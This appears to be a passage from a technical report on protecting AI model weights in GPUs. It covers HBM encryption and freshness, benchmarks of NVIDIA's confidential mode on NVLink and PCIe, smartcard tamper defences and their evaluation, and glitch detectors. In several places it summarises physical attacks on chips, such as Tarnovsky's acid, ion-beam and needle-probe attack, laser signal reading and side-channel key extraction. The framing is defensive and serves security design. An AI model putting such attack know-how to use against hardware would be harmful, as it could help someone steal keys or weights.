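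Toleo offers a compromise by keeping data and MACs in ordinary memory and storing only the counters in a small trusted memory with its own logic. This trusted memory replaces the tree. Dong and colleagues compressed the counters to 1/240 of the size of the data. In most programs, freshness added only 1 to 2 percent to the overhead of encryption and MACs, but it added 11 percent in the database program memcached, which accesses memory irregularly. At the same compression ratio, Rubin's 288 GB would need 1.2 GB of counters. One stack with a trusted base die could hold them, so the GPU would have to trust one stack instead of eight.

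These designs assume that an attacker cannot tamper with the connections inside the package. Dong and colleagues argue that attaching wires to them would inevitably destroy the chip. The laser experiment on a silicon interposer undermines this assumption for reading signals, but the laser does not change the signals it reads. Replaying data or discarding writes inside a finished package would be considerably harder than reading signals.

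A state is more likely to tamper with the stack before assembly, and a secure channel does not protect against that. A malicious base die could discard a write, advance its counter correctly and return the old data with a valid MAC. An integrity tree on the GPU would detect this because it relies on nothing outside the GPU die. A tree over just the page tables, programs and settings therefore looks like a better first step than a secure channel to every stack.

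### Error correction, testing and heat

Error correction works with encrypted memory if the data is encrypted before the check bits are calculated. According to TrendForce, the base die handles error correction for the DRAM layers above it. If the GPU encrypts first, the memory calculates its check bits from the ciphertext and can repair a flipped bit without the key, before the GPU decrypts the data. If the GPU added its own check bits before encrypting with AES-XTS, one flipped bit in the DRAM would scramble 16 bytes on decryption, more than ordinary check bits could repair.

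A patent application listed by Docoh covers another arrangement, which encrypts data together with its check bits using ciphers that work on one small symbol at a time. Such a cipher should confine an error to one symbol, which the error-correcting code could still repair after decryption.

Replacing faulty memory rows with spares should not interfere with encryption on the GPU die, because the memory redirects the address internally and the GPU still encrypts and decrypts with the original address.

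Testing is more awkward because engineers look for weak cells by writing particular patterns, such as a row of ones between rows of zeros, and encryption turns every pattern into apparent noise. They therefore need a way to turn encryption off. An attacker who turned it off before the owner loaded a model would get the weights in plaintext, so the GPU should record the setting in its attestation report and allow it to change only after a reset that clears the memory.

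Test connections create another risk if the base die does the encryption. The Samsung patent *High Bandwidth Memory Device and System Device Having the Same* describes a base die that can copy commands and data arriving from the processor to a separate set of direct-access terminals. An attacker who opened the package might reach those terminals. If the base die did the encryption and the link from the GPU was unprotected, the terminals would carry the unencrypted weights, rather than the ciphertext they would carry if the GPU die did the encryption.

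Heat is a stronger objection to putting full encryption in the base die. On Rubin, AES-256 would draw 3.5 to 16 watts in each stack, or 7 to 32 watts with an encrypted link, directly beneath DRAM that loses its charge faster as it warms up. Those figures assume a 3 nm-class process. Micron makes its HBM4 base die on a DRAM process, and *SecDDR* uses measurements from 45 nm logic to represent circuits on that kind of process. Based on those measurements, each engine takes 0.15 square millimetres, and even AES-128 for one Rubin stack would need about 54 square millimetres and 45 watts, which is probably infeasible.

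Newer base dies use less power, which leaves more room for encryption circuits. TSMC told Tom's Hardware that its new base dies run at 0.75 to 0.8 volts instead of 1.1 and are up to twice as power-efficient as HBM3E base dies. Memory makers are also working on cooling. Patsnap describes a 2025 Micron patent for vertical connections that only conduct heat from the base die up through the stack. A GPU die also gets hot, but it is in direct contact with the cooler and contains no DRAM.

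### Several suppliers and no announced product

A GPU maker that buys HBM from more than one supplier would need each of them to build the same security protocol on a different process and to protect its own identity keys, and an attacker would target the weakest implementation. Agreeing on a common protocol could become harder with custom HBM, because each large customer may want a different base die. Synopsys' *High Bandwidth Memory (HBM) at the AI Crossroads* describes an industry forum where Samsung's Harry Yoon predicted that demand for custom HBM would continue to rise. Encryption on the GPU die avoids the need for suppliers to agree because it works with any supplier's standard stack.

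Parts of a common protocol exist. A tutorial from UCIe (2023) covers SPDM, a protocol that devices use to prove their identity to each other, and authentication of a die's firmware. Authentication does not by itself encrypt the data on the link, so a genuine custom base die connected through UCIe could still send weights in plaintext.

Suppliers already sell encryption engines for the processor side. Synopsys' *Memory Security and Ultra High-Performance AES-XTS Encryption/Decryption* advertises designs that scale to terabits per second. No vendor statement or patent on encryption in the base die appears to be public. Tom's Hardware's *Micron's HBM4E heralds a new era of customized memory for AI GPUs* suggests only that custom base dies might include security algorithms, which is the outlet's speculation and not a Micron plan. Patent applications usually stay secret for 18 months, and custom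 base dies are confidential products, so a memory maker could be working on encryption in secret.

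## Benchmarks of encrypted NVLink and PCIe

NVIDIA sells GPUs that encrypt the links between them at hundreds of gigabytes per second, though it has not said it encrypts HBM. Companies that tested these GPUs found that confidential mode reduces NVLink's bandwidth by about 11 to 18 percent and adds roughly 10 microseconds to small transfers. Text generation typically slows by 1 to 7 percent if the software suits confidential mode, but can slow by half or more if it doesn't. Most of that slowdown comes from how the CPU and GPU exchange commands and data, and little of it from the cipher. This is encouraging for HBM encryption, but HBM has several times NVLink's bandwidth and would need a far shorter delay.

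### How AES-GCM protects a link

Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that NVIDIA's GPUs use AES-GCM with a 256-bit key. The sender gives each message a new 96-bit number, the initialisation vector (IV). For a message of two 16-byte blocks, P₁ and P₂, it calculates two blocks of ciphertext and a tag, which is the message's MAC:

C₁ = P₁ ⊕ AES(IV, 2)

C₂ = P₂ ⊕ AES(IV, 3)

tag = C₁·H³ ⊕ C₂·H² ⊕ L·H ⊕ AES(IV, 1)

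Here H is the encryption of a block of zeros, L encodes the length of the message, and the dot is a special multiplication of 128-bit numbers. None of the AES calculations depends on the data, so a circuit can do them in parallel and in advance. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that dedicated hardware can therefore encrypt with almost no delay and send the tag separately.

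The receiver counts messages itself and never relies on an IV sent over the link. If an attacker replays message 7 when the receiver expects message 12, the receiver calculates the tag with the IV for message 12 and rejects the replay.

An IV must never repeat under the same key. Nertney and Mandakolathur put the limit at 2⁹⁶ − 1 messages, which would take over two trillion years to reach at a billion messages per second. But NVIDIA warns in its release notes that running out of IVs will crash applications in Hopper's eight-GPU mode, so the part of the IV that counts messages is probably much shorter than 96 bits. A new key restarts the count, but in August 2025 the software could not change keys during a session on Blackwell either.

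### Bounce buffers and direct access

Data sent to the GPU passes through a staging buffer in shared memory, also called a bounce buffer, because the GPU cannot read the private memory of a confidential virtual machine. A CPU core encrypts the data in software.

PCIe IDE moves the encryption into circuits at both ends of the link. A companion standard, TDISP, lets the virtual machine check the GPU's identity and then give it direct access to private memory, which makes the bounce buffer unnecessary. The CPU and GPU must both support the two standards, and any PCIe switch between them must pass the encrypted traffic through. *CVM-Store* (October 2026), a paper on storage for confidential virtual machines, describes TDISP as not yet widely available commercially.

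| | Bounce buffer | PCIe IDE with TDISP |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption on the CPU side | Software on a CPU core | Circuits at the PCIe port |
| GPU access to private memory | None | Direct, once the virtual machine accepts the GPU |
| Extra copy through shared memory | Yes | No |
| Speed on Blackwell | About 10 GB/s in a typical program | No published measurement |

The 10 GB/s figure comes from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, in which Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid of Confidential.ai tested a server with eight B200s. A single CPU core in that server can encrypt at most 13.9 GB/s, and each GPU's secure session uses only one core. Using more threads slowed transfers to the GPU, which ran at 5.4 GB/s with 16 threads.

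Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, measured a similar drop on a B300, from 55 to 11 GB/s. At the lower speed, filling the GPU's 288 GB of memory takes 26 seconds instead of five. Yin and Wang work for Phala Network, the company behind the dstack toolkit. They recovered much of the speed by running transfers from several processes at once, which reached 34 GB/s. This works because each CUDA context (the set of resources a program holds on the GPU) has its own secure channels. Spreading the work over several contexts and preparing them in advance cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4.

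The cipher was not the bottleneck. When Yin and Wang turned off only the fastest versions of the CPU's AES instructions, two-way traffic fell by 3.4 percent. Turning off all the AES instructions reduced it from 40 to 5.5 GB/s. NVIDIA still advises customers to install a recent version of OpenSSL, the library that does the encryption, because recent versions use wider CPU instructions.

### NVLink bandwidth and delay

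Encrypting traffic between GPUs was impractical on Hopper because NVLink had no encryption circuits. Gu and colleagues describe a secure transfer without them, in which the sending GPU would encrypt the data into a staging buffer and the receiving GPU would copy it out and decrypt it. NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption from Hopper's eight-GPU mode to improve performance. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a respondent pointed out that analysers for tapping a proprietary link may be hard to obtain, but this difficulty would be unlikely to stop a state.

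According to another thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, Blackwell has encryption hardware in NVLink that runs at or near the link's full speed. A customer in that thread also confirmed that the encryption works on eight B200s. Asad and Grunseid measured NVLink on four of their eight GPUs.

| Test on four B200s | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
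| Read by a copy engine | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Write by a copy engine | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| Read by the compute units | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
| Write by the compute units | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Small write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The figures in the first four rows are too high for four GPUs sending at once, since a B200's NVLink carries at most 900 GB/s in each direction. They are probably totals over the 12 possible sender-receiver pairs. If so, a single write ran at about 770 GB/s in normal mode and 690 GB/s in confidential mode.

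In an all-reduce, the GPUs add up their partial results and each receives the total. In an all-to-all, every GPU sends a different piece of data to every other GPU. Asad and Grunseid list a 10 percent loss for both and suggest that overlapping transfers hide some of the overhead. However, the losses calculated from their bandwidth figures are 16 percent for all-reduce and 13 percent for all-to-all, no better than for plain copies.

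Verma and Drean of Tinfoil tested eight B300s and eight H200s. In confidential mode, the B300s kept 89 percent of their bandwidth for large transfers, and each exchange took 10 to 15 microseconds longer. The H200s, whose NVLink traffic is in plaintext, kept 94 percent, and each exchange took 9 to 13 microseconds longer. If confidential mode also reduces the B300s' bandwidth by 6 percent for reasons other than link encryption, encryption would account for the remaining loss of about 5 percent.

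The extra delay matters more than the lost bandwidth unless a transfer is large. Adding the delay of a small write to the time needed to move the data gives a rough estimate:

| Data sent | Normal mode | Confidential mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 KB | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 |
| 1 MB | 5.0 µs | 16 µs | 3.2 |
| 100 MB | 133 µs | 159 µs | 1.2 |
| 1 GB | 1,295 µs | 1,464 µs | 1.13 |

A large model generating text for 32 users at once might send about half a megabyte in each all-reduce. With 60 layers and two all-reduces per layer, an extra 10.8 microseconds per all-reduce would add 1.3 milliseconds to the time needed to generate each token.

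Some software evidently avoids this delay. Asad and Grunseid ran a large model across eight B200s for a single user and got a token about every 5.7 milliseconds, whether confidential mode was on or off. An unavoidable delay of 1.3 milliseconds would have been easy to see. Together with the nearly identical delay on Hopper, this suggests that the 10-microsecond delay comes mostly from how confidential mode starts each operation. Verma and Drean suspect that the GPU's secure firmware is the cause, but they could not confirm this because the firmware is closed.

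### Why text generation slows by 1 percent or by half

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* gives the company's own figures for a 397-billion-parameter model on B300s. The table compares them with the other published results. SGLang and vLLM are programs for running language models, and "adapted" means the testers used a version modified for confidential mode.

| Tester | GPUs | Software | Throughput lost |
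|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300s | SGLang, adapted | 1–7.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | SGLang, adapted | 0–14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | SGLang, standard | 34–39% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 | vLLM, standard | 13–28% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | vLLM, standard | 30–57% |

Software explains most of the spread. The CPU directs the GPU with a stream of commands, and confidential mode encrypts them. Asad and Grunseid found that sending one command took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In one vLLM test, the CPU sent about 185 commands per step, where a step produces one token for each user:

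185 × 12 microseconds = 2.2 milliseconds

The measured slowdown was 2.28 milliseconds on a step that normally takes 4.5 milliseconds. A program can avoid most of this slowdown by recording its commands once as a "CUDA graph" and replaying them all with a single command. In a synthetic test, doing this reduced the slowdown from 141 percent to 4 percent.

The CPU also has to read back each new token. Normally it prepares the next step while the copy runs. In confidential mode it has to wait for the copy to finish, which leaves the GPU idle. The adapted software waits in a separate thread instead. With this change and a few others, Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of under 1 percent for a 72-billion-parameter model on one B200. However, they compared this with an 8-billion-parameter model on standard software, and the larger model would have lost less anyway because it does more computing per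 command.

Yin and Wang propose a different main cause, attributing nearly all of vLLM's slowdown to small copies from CPU to GPU, which took 44 times as long as usual. But removing or combining those copies barely helped, which suggests that much of that time was spent waiting for other work. Turning off vLLM's overlapped scheduling, a single setting, recovered 57 percent of the loss.

The loss also depends on the workload. On Asad and Grunseid's eight B200s, it was 14 percent when the model generated 256 tokens per answer and about 1 percent when it generated 2,048. They attribute this to the large all-reduces that the GPUs perform while processing the prompt, which takes up a larger share of the total time when answers are short. Splitting the same model across four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss to 1.5 percent and kept 94 percent of the throughput.

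In NVIDIA's 14 tests, confidential mode averaged 96 percent of normal performance, and only two tests reached the advertised "up to 98%". The baseline left out symmetric memory, an SGLang option that can speed up exchanges between GPUs. A customer who normally uses that option and has to give it up in confidential mode would lose more performance than NVIDIA measured.

All four groups of testers work for companies that sell confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting small losses. Tinfoil and Phala Network also published large losses, which makes their figures somewhat more credible, though both companies also have an interest in showing that customers need expert help. Many of the results come from a single run. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16 percent loss on a task where the actual loss is 2 percent, because they had not restarted the server after an earlier test.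 At least three of the four groups switched on the CPU's memory encryption along with the GPU's confidential mode, so their figures cover more than link encryption.

### Training

Asad and Grunseid report that training on eight B200s slows by 10 to 13 percent, while Verma and Drean report 18 to 32 percent. The first range measures extra time per step and excludes a test with 8-bit numbers, in which each step took 24 percent longer. The second range measures lost throughput. The two ranges still differ when both are expressed as lost throughput.

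| GPUs | Training run | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| Eight B200s | 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 10% |
| Eight B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit | 12% |
| Eight B200s | 41-billion-parameter model, 8-bit | 19% |
| Eight B300s | 70-billion-parameter model, all weights | 21% |
| Eight B300s | 70-billion-parameter model, LoRA | 30% |
| Eight H200s | 31-billion-parameter model, all weights | 18% |
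| Eight H200s | 31-billion-parameter model, LoRA | 32% |

LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Each step involves less computing but nearly as many commands and exchanges, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of the step's time. Faster 8-bit arithmetic should have a similar effect.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole performance loss in training to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean's results make that doubtful, because the H200s lost about as much performance as the B300s without encrypting NVLink. The two groups used different models and training software, so nobody can yet separate the effect of the cipher from the effects of the other changes confidential mode makes.

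### A switch that adds numbers needs plaintext

NVSwitch chips can do more than forward data. In normal mode they can perform an all-reduce themselves: each GPU sends its partial result to the switch once, and the switch adds the results and returns the total. Without this help, the GPUs commonly pass data around a ring, and with N GPUs each one has to send

2 × (N − 1) / N

times as much data as its own partial result. For eight GPUs that is 1.75 times, and the GPUs also have to do the additions.

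A switch cannot add numbers that it cannot decrypt. Suppose two GPUs hold 3 and 4, and their four-bit keystreams are 5 and 9. The ciphertexts are 3 ⊕ 5 = 6 and 4 ⊕ 9 = 13. Their sum is 19, which overflows to 3 in four bits. A GPU that removes both keystreams gets 3 ⊕ 5 ⊕ 9 = 15 instead of the correct sum, 7.

A designer could combine data and keystream by addition instead of exclusive-or, then subtract the sum of the keystreams from the total. That works for whole numbers, but AI models mostly use floating-point numbers, which a circuit can add only after matching their exponents. The switch would also need a way to produce a valid tag for a total it cannot read.

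NVIDIA therefore had to either trust the switch or give up using it for arithmetic. Blackwell's switches only forward ciphertext, and confidential mode disables multicast, the set of functions that software uses to make the switch copy or add data. Software instead uses encrypted transfers between pairs of GPUs.

Verma and Drean present this as an advantage of Hopper's trusted switches. But NVIDIA's release notes from August 2025 list six multicast functions as unsupported in Hopper's eight-GPU confidential mode, so customers may have had to trust the switches without getting the benefit. None of the benchmarks measures the slowdown from losing multicast separately from the slowdown from encryption.

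For weights that a state might try to steal, Blackwell's arrangement is safer. An attacker who opens a switch or taps the board around it gets ciphertext, but could still see how much data each GPU sends and when. Yin and Wang also point out that the host runs the software that divides the switches among customers, and that attestation doesn't cover this software or the routing tables. A hostile host could misdirect traffic, but the GPU that received it should not have the key to decrypt it.

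### Rubin's 72 GPUs

The choice matters more in a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. Its NVLink switches can move 3.6 TB/s per GPU and perform 14.4 teraflops of arithmetic in the network, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. In a ring, the 72 GPUs would have to send 1.97 times as much data as they would if the switches did the addition.

NVIDIA promises "near-unencrypted performance" for the rack in confidential mode but has published no measurements. It also does not appear to have said whether the switches can still add numbers in that mode. If the rack's single security domain includes the switches, they may have their own attestation and decrypt data internally. The switch chips would then also hold plaintext, and the SL5 draft standard would require the same physical protection for them as for the GPUs. If the switches only forward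 ciphertext, as on Blackwell, customers lose the in-switch arithmetic that NVIDIA advertises. A buyer should ask NVIDIA which design it uses before relying on either the security or the speed.

### Traffic between racks

Training runs that span many racks also send data through network cards. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that NVIDIA's DOCA software offers encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second, or 100 GB/s, across Vera Rubin racks. Network cards with built-in encryption at that speed are already common, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

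The harder part is getting data from the GPU to the card. Normally the card reads GPU memory directly through GPUDirect RDMA, but NVIDIA's release notes list this feature as incompatible with confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid explain that data must instead travel through the CPUs of both servers, using bounce buffers, to reach the other GPU. At 10 GB/s, that path is a tenth as fast as the network. Sending the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model from one GPU to another, about 140 GB in 16-bit form, would take 14 seconds instead of 1.4. They did not test transfers between servers, so the speed of this path is an estimate based on the PCIe speed.

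TDISP could restore the direct path if the GPU and the network card both supported it. The customer would then have to trust the card too, because it would receive plaintext before encrypting it for the network. If the customer doesn't want to trust the card, the GPU or the confidential virtual machine must encrypt the data before the card receives it.

Two open standards address the same links. UALink, a rival to NVLink whose backers include AMD, defines an optional security layer that encrypts traffic between accelerators. Ultra Ethernet, a set of changes to Ethernet for AI and scientific computing, encrypts traffic in the layer that manages connections between end points, so ordinary switches can forward packets without decrypting them. Both could give customers encryption that does not depend on NVIDIA, but there appear to be no public benchmarks of either in confidential mode. UALink's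 designers face the same dilemma as NVSwitch's if the switches are to add numbers in transit.

### From links to memory

The B200 can send and receive a combined 1.8 TB/s over NVLink. If its encryption hardware keeps up with that, it already encrypts and decrypts slightly more than the RTX PRO 6000 does for its memory. The B200's HBM has a little over four times NVLink's bandwidth. On Rubin the ratio is 5.3, based on current specifications of 19.2 TB/s for HBM and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink. It would have been about six at the 22 TB/s NVIDIA first announced for the HBM. To encrypt HBM, NVIDIA would therefore need several times as much of a circuit it already builds into its GPUs, which is consistent with the earlier estimate of about 1 percent of the silicon.

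*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives a higher estimate for links: encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3 percent of the GPU's computing power, energy or board space. It assumes 75 operations per byte and compares them with the GPU's total arithmetic capacity. By that method, encrypting the H100's HBM traffic would take nearly 13 percent. Measurements of AES circuits are a better guide, because dedicated hardware does the same work with much less silicon and power.

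The 10 nanoseconds that memory encryption added on an Intel CPU are a much better guide to the delay from encrypting HBM than the 10 microseconds on NVLink, provided that no firmware takes part in individual reads. The NVLink delay seems to come from starting each operation, and a memory controller with a fixed key has nothing to set up for each read. A delay of 10 microseconds would be far too long for memory. An HBM read now takes several hundred nanoseconds, so it would take at least 20 times as long, and keeping a B200 busy would require an extra 86 MB of data in flight at all times, compared with about 4 MB in total now.

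Tags may explain some of NVLink's lost bandwidth. Sending a 16-byte tag with every 128 bytes of data would leave 128/144, or 89 percent, of the bandwidth for data, which is the share Verma and Drean measured on Blackwell. This could be a coincidence, because NVIDIA hasn't published how often NVLink sends a tag, and Hopper lost 6 percent without encrypting the link. If tags are the reason, the NVLink result matches the GPU simulations, in which detecting altered data used more bandwidth than encrypting it. HBM could avoid most of that loss for weights by using one MAC per 4 KB.

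NVLink offers no evidence about freshness in memory, because counting messages is enough to protect a link but not a memory.

One benchmark tests HBM directly. Yin and Wang found that a B300 read or wrote 1 GiB of memory at 3,156 GB/s in normal mode and 2,879 GB/s in confidential mode, a loss of 9 percent. The loss may come from slower commands rather than memory encryption. Both speeds are far below the 8 TB/s that the GPU's HBM can deliver, and the transfer takes only 33 microseconds longer in confidential mode (373 instead of 340). That is less than the 41 microseconds that Verma and Drean measured for starting one operation on a B300 and waiting for it to finish. Repeating the test with much larger transfers would distinguish the two explanations, because a fixed delay would become negligible, while encryption that reduced bandwidth would still lower the speed by 9 percent.

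## Evaluated tamper-resistant products and what scales to a GPU

Makers of smartcard chips and bank security modules pay laboratories to attack their products before customers rely on them, so these products provide the best evidence of what physical defences can achieve. Most of their defences would be impractical across a whole GPU, which has several hundred times the area of a smartcard chip and draws tens of thousands of times the power. These defences would, however, fit in a small block that holds the GPU's keys, which could protect the identity key. Weights in the compute units would stay exposed unless the owner also sealed the GPU in an enclosure or guarded the building.

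### How a smartcard chip defends itself

A smartcard chip stores a secret, such as a payment key, that its owner might profit from extracting. Its maker therefore has to assume that the attacker owns the chip and has plenty of time. *How Secure is Your Chip?*, a white paper by Laackmann and Janke for the German chip maker Infineon, describes how the industry added new defences as attackers overcame the old ones.

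Early attackers placed fine needles on a chip's wires to read its signals. Chip makers responded with active shields, dense layers of extra wires above the circuits. The chip sends changing signals through the shield and checks that they arrive, so cutting a hole sets off an alarm. But an attacker with a focused ion beam can first lay a new wire around the planned hole. Laackmann and Janke therefore consider shields of limited use and recommend encrypting the signals underneath.

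Sensors detect conditions an attacker might create. Infineon's *IFX_CCI_00007Ah/8Fh A11/R11/M11 Security Target Lite* (2025) covers a current chip, the SLC22, which has sensors for voltage, temperature and light. It also detects a slow clock, which would let an attacker follow a program step by step. The chip resets if a reading leaves its permitted range. Each sensor protects only the area around it, and Infineon concedes that a future laser with a narrower beam might get past the light sensors.

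The SLC22 therefore also has two CPU cores that run the same instructions in step. If a laser makes one core skip an instruction, the cores' results differ and the chip raises an alarm. Some older designs ran each operation twice on one core, which can halve the speed and fails if the attacker injects the same fault twice.

Chips also check their memory for changes. A parity bit, which records whether a word contains an odd or even number of ones, misses about half of all random changes. The SLC22 stores 28 check bits with the data in its working memory, so a random change should escape detection about once in 268 million attempts.

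Infineon's Integrity Guard combines duplicated cores with encrypted internal signals. Silicon Trust's *German BSI certifies Infineon's Integrity Guard security technology and SLE78 family* (2010) explains that data in these chips stay encrypted even while the CPU calculates with them. An attacker who probes an internal wire with a needle therefore picks up only ciphertext. According to Laackmann and Janke, the two cores can also use different, changing keys, which makes it harder to inject the same fault into both.

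### How evaluators score an attack

ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) contains the European Union's rules for judging these chips. The laboratory gives each attack two sets of points, one for working it out and one for repeating it on another chip by following written instructions.

| Factor | Example of a low score | Example of a high score |
|---|---|---|
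| Time | Under an hour: 0 + 0 | Over four months: 6 + 10 |
| Expertise | None: 0 + 0 | Experts in several fields: 7 + 6 |
| Knowledge of the design | Public: 0 + 0 | Closely guarded by the maker: 6 + 5 |
| Chips needed | Under 10: 0 + 0 | Over 100: 3 + 6 |
| Equipment | None: 0 + 0 | Several kinds of rare equipment: 7 + 8 |
| Special test samples | None: 0 | Samples that never leave the maker: 9 |

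A chip earns the top rating, "High", if every attack the evaluators find scores at least 31 points. The equipment score depends mainly on purchase price, with tools under €10,000 counting as standard and those over €200,000 as bespoke.

These rules give little weight to the argument that opening a GPU package would probably destroy the silicon. A package adds only three points if removing it carries a high risk of fatal damage. It adds six if removing it takes several experts and rare custom tools, which is less than a fifth of the total needed for the top rating.

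Evaluators also consider "sibling products", which share features with the tested chip but have weaker protection. The mining card built on the A100's die might count as one, since an attacker could practise on it cheaply.

The top rating demands much less than SL5. ENISA expects laboratory testing of a new chip to take about three person-months. The draft SL5 standard assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years. Two years of such an operation would take about 8,000 times as much labour as the laboratory testing.

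### A certified chip that one person broke

In 2010 the security researcher Christopher Tarnovsky announced a successful attack on an Infineon chip that many PCs used to store encryption keys. Wilson identifies the chip as the SLE 66 CL PE in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (2010). sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* lists a 2007 certificate for chips in that family, and the certificate included the highest rating then available for resistance to attack.

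According to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*, Tarnovsky dissolved the package in acid, used rust remover to help strip away the mesh of wires, and tapped an internal connection with a tiny needle. The attack also required a focused ion beam and took six months to develop, partly because the chip's software contained traps for intruders.

The memory was encrypted, but the CPU needed plaintext. In the slides on the general method in *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor*, Tarnovsky (2010) advises attackers to find the "clear" data bus near the CPU core and read the program there. Encrypting HBM would likewise leave plaintext on the GPU die.

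ENISA's current table gives a rough score for Tarnovsky's attack, assuming it needed fewer than ten chips and would take less than a week to repeat.

| Factor | Working it out | Repeating it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6 | 4 |
| Expertise: one expert | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge: public | 0 | 0 |
| Chips: fewer than ten | 0 | 0 |
| Equipment: high-end ion beam | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 16 | 14 |

The total is 30, one point short of what the top rating requires. If repeating the attack took two weeks, the total would be 32 and the chip could keep its rating. A chip can therefore hold the top rating even if one skilled person with access to an ion beam can break it, and any capable state can carry out such an attack.

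Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible and that independent tests had found it too difficult to affect many users. That standard is reasonable for PCs but not for model weights, where a single theft may be enough.

Integrity Guard fixed the weakness that Tarnovsky had exploited, but Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab later extracted a signing key from an Integrity Guard chip without probing its wires. The time Infineon's cryptographic software took to calculate an inverse depended on the secret number involved, so a few minutes of electromagnetic measurements were enough to recover the key. The flaw had gone undetected for 14 years and through about 80 evaluations at the highest level. A GPU's security block would also have to run firmware, and its hardware could not compensate for a mistake of this kind.

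### The same defences on a GPU die

A B200 draws about 1,000 watts. At roughly 0.8 volts, that is 1,250 amps, which reaches the die through thousands of solder bumps and the die's thickest wiring layers. An active shield would take space from the power wiring in those layers and would need a gap at every bump. If the wiring normally loses 40 millivolts and the shield takes a tenth of the metal, the loss would rise to about 44 millivolts, wasting about 6 more watts.

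That would be tolerable, but the shield would cover the front of a Hopper or Blackwell die, and laser attacks come through the back. A future GPU with power wiring on the back could include shield wires there.

Light sensors would also have to cover a much larger area on a GPU. With one sensor every 50 micrometres, a block of 4 square millimetres needs 1,600 sensors, while the B200's two dies need about 640,000. The sensors might stop a laser that injects faults but miss one that reads signals using infrared light with a wavelength above 1.1 micrometres, which releases very little charge in silicon.

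Voltage sensors could mistake a GPU's normal operation for an attack, because its current can change by hundreds of amps when its compute units start or stop together, which makes the voltage dip. No one appears to have published how often glitch detectors misfire on a GPU, but the rate would have to be very low. If each of the 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt data centre had one false alarm a year, the data centre would have about 110 a day, and a training run across all the GPUs would stop about every 13 minutes. To limit the data centre to one false alarm a month, each GPU would have to go more than 3,000 years without one, on average.

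A smartcard can reset at the slightest sign of tampering because it loses only a fraction of a second, but a GPU that resets has to reload its model and may interrupt thousands of other GPUs. A designer could have the GPU erase its keys only when sensors near them raise an alarm, and log alarms from sensors among the compute units. An attacker could then make more attempts to disturb the compute units without triggering erasure.

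Duplicating all of a GPU's logic is impractical. With the same amount of silicon and power, the GPU would do half as much work, so a customer who now needs 40,000 GPUs would need 80,000. Duplication also wouldn't stop someone from reading the weights. Detecting errors with check bits on caches and internal connections, for example, would take much less extra silicon and power.

Calculating with hidden data would be just as expensive. One simple way to hide a weight w is to add a random number r, then multiply both numbers by the input x and subtract:

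(w + r)·x − r·x = w·x

If w is 3, r is 5 and x is 2, the chip calculates (3 + 5) × 2 − 5 × 2 = 16 − 10 = 6. An attacker has to read both 8 and 5 to find the weight. But the GPU needs two multiplications instead of one, and the method works cleanly only for whole numbers. With floating-point numbers, a large r would cause some digits of w to be rounded away. Other steps in a neural network, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, can't be done on the two parts separately.

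### Intel's glitch detector

Intel already ships a detector that could suit part of a GPU. *Tunable Replica Circuit for Fault-Injection Detection* (Nemiroff and Tokunaga, 2022) describes a circuit that sends a signal through a chain of gates and checks whether it arrives before the next clock tick. Intel adjusts the chain to be slower than the circuits it protects, so when a voltage drop slows both, the chain fails first.

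Suppose the clock ticks every 500 picoseconds, the slowest real circuit needs 400, and the chain needs 450.

| Slowdown | Real circuit | Chain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 ps | 450 ps | Normal operation |
| 10% | 440 ps | 495 ps | Normal operation |
| 15% | 460 ps | 518 ps | Alarm before any error |
| 30% | 520 ps | 585 ps | Alarm, but an error is possible |

The best setting depends on how much the voltage varies in normal use. If a GPU's ordinary changes in load slowed its circuits by 15 percent, this detector would raise false alarms. A shorter chain would avoid these false alarms but leave less time to react to an attack.

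The same circuit can detect voltage, clock, temperature and some electromagnetic attacks, and it is small and easy to move to a new manufacturing process. It misses an attack that raises the voltage and clock speed together, because the two effects cancel out.

Intel's first calibration of the detector missed some glitches. After Intel changed the threshold, the detector caught glitches of every length tested and raised no false alarms. Intel then hired the security laboratory Riscure, which could not break the protected processor with voltage, clock or electromagnetic faults. Nemiroff and Tokunaga leave lasers and probing out of scope.

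Intel introduced the detector with its 12th-generation Core processors, but it protects only the management engine, a small security processor in the chipset. An alarm resets only that engine. The detector's success there does not show that it would work across a whole GPU. The closest equivalent on a GPU would be a detector for the security processor, preferably with its own low-noise power supply.

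*Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor with End-to-End Design Automation* (He, Su and Yang, 2025) proposes monitors that automated tools can spread across a design. This could reduce the work of protecting a larger area, but each monitor would need a lower false-alarm rate as more are added.

### A small block for the keys

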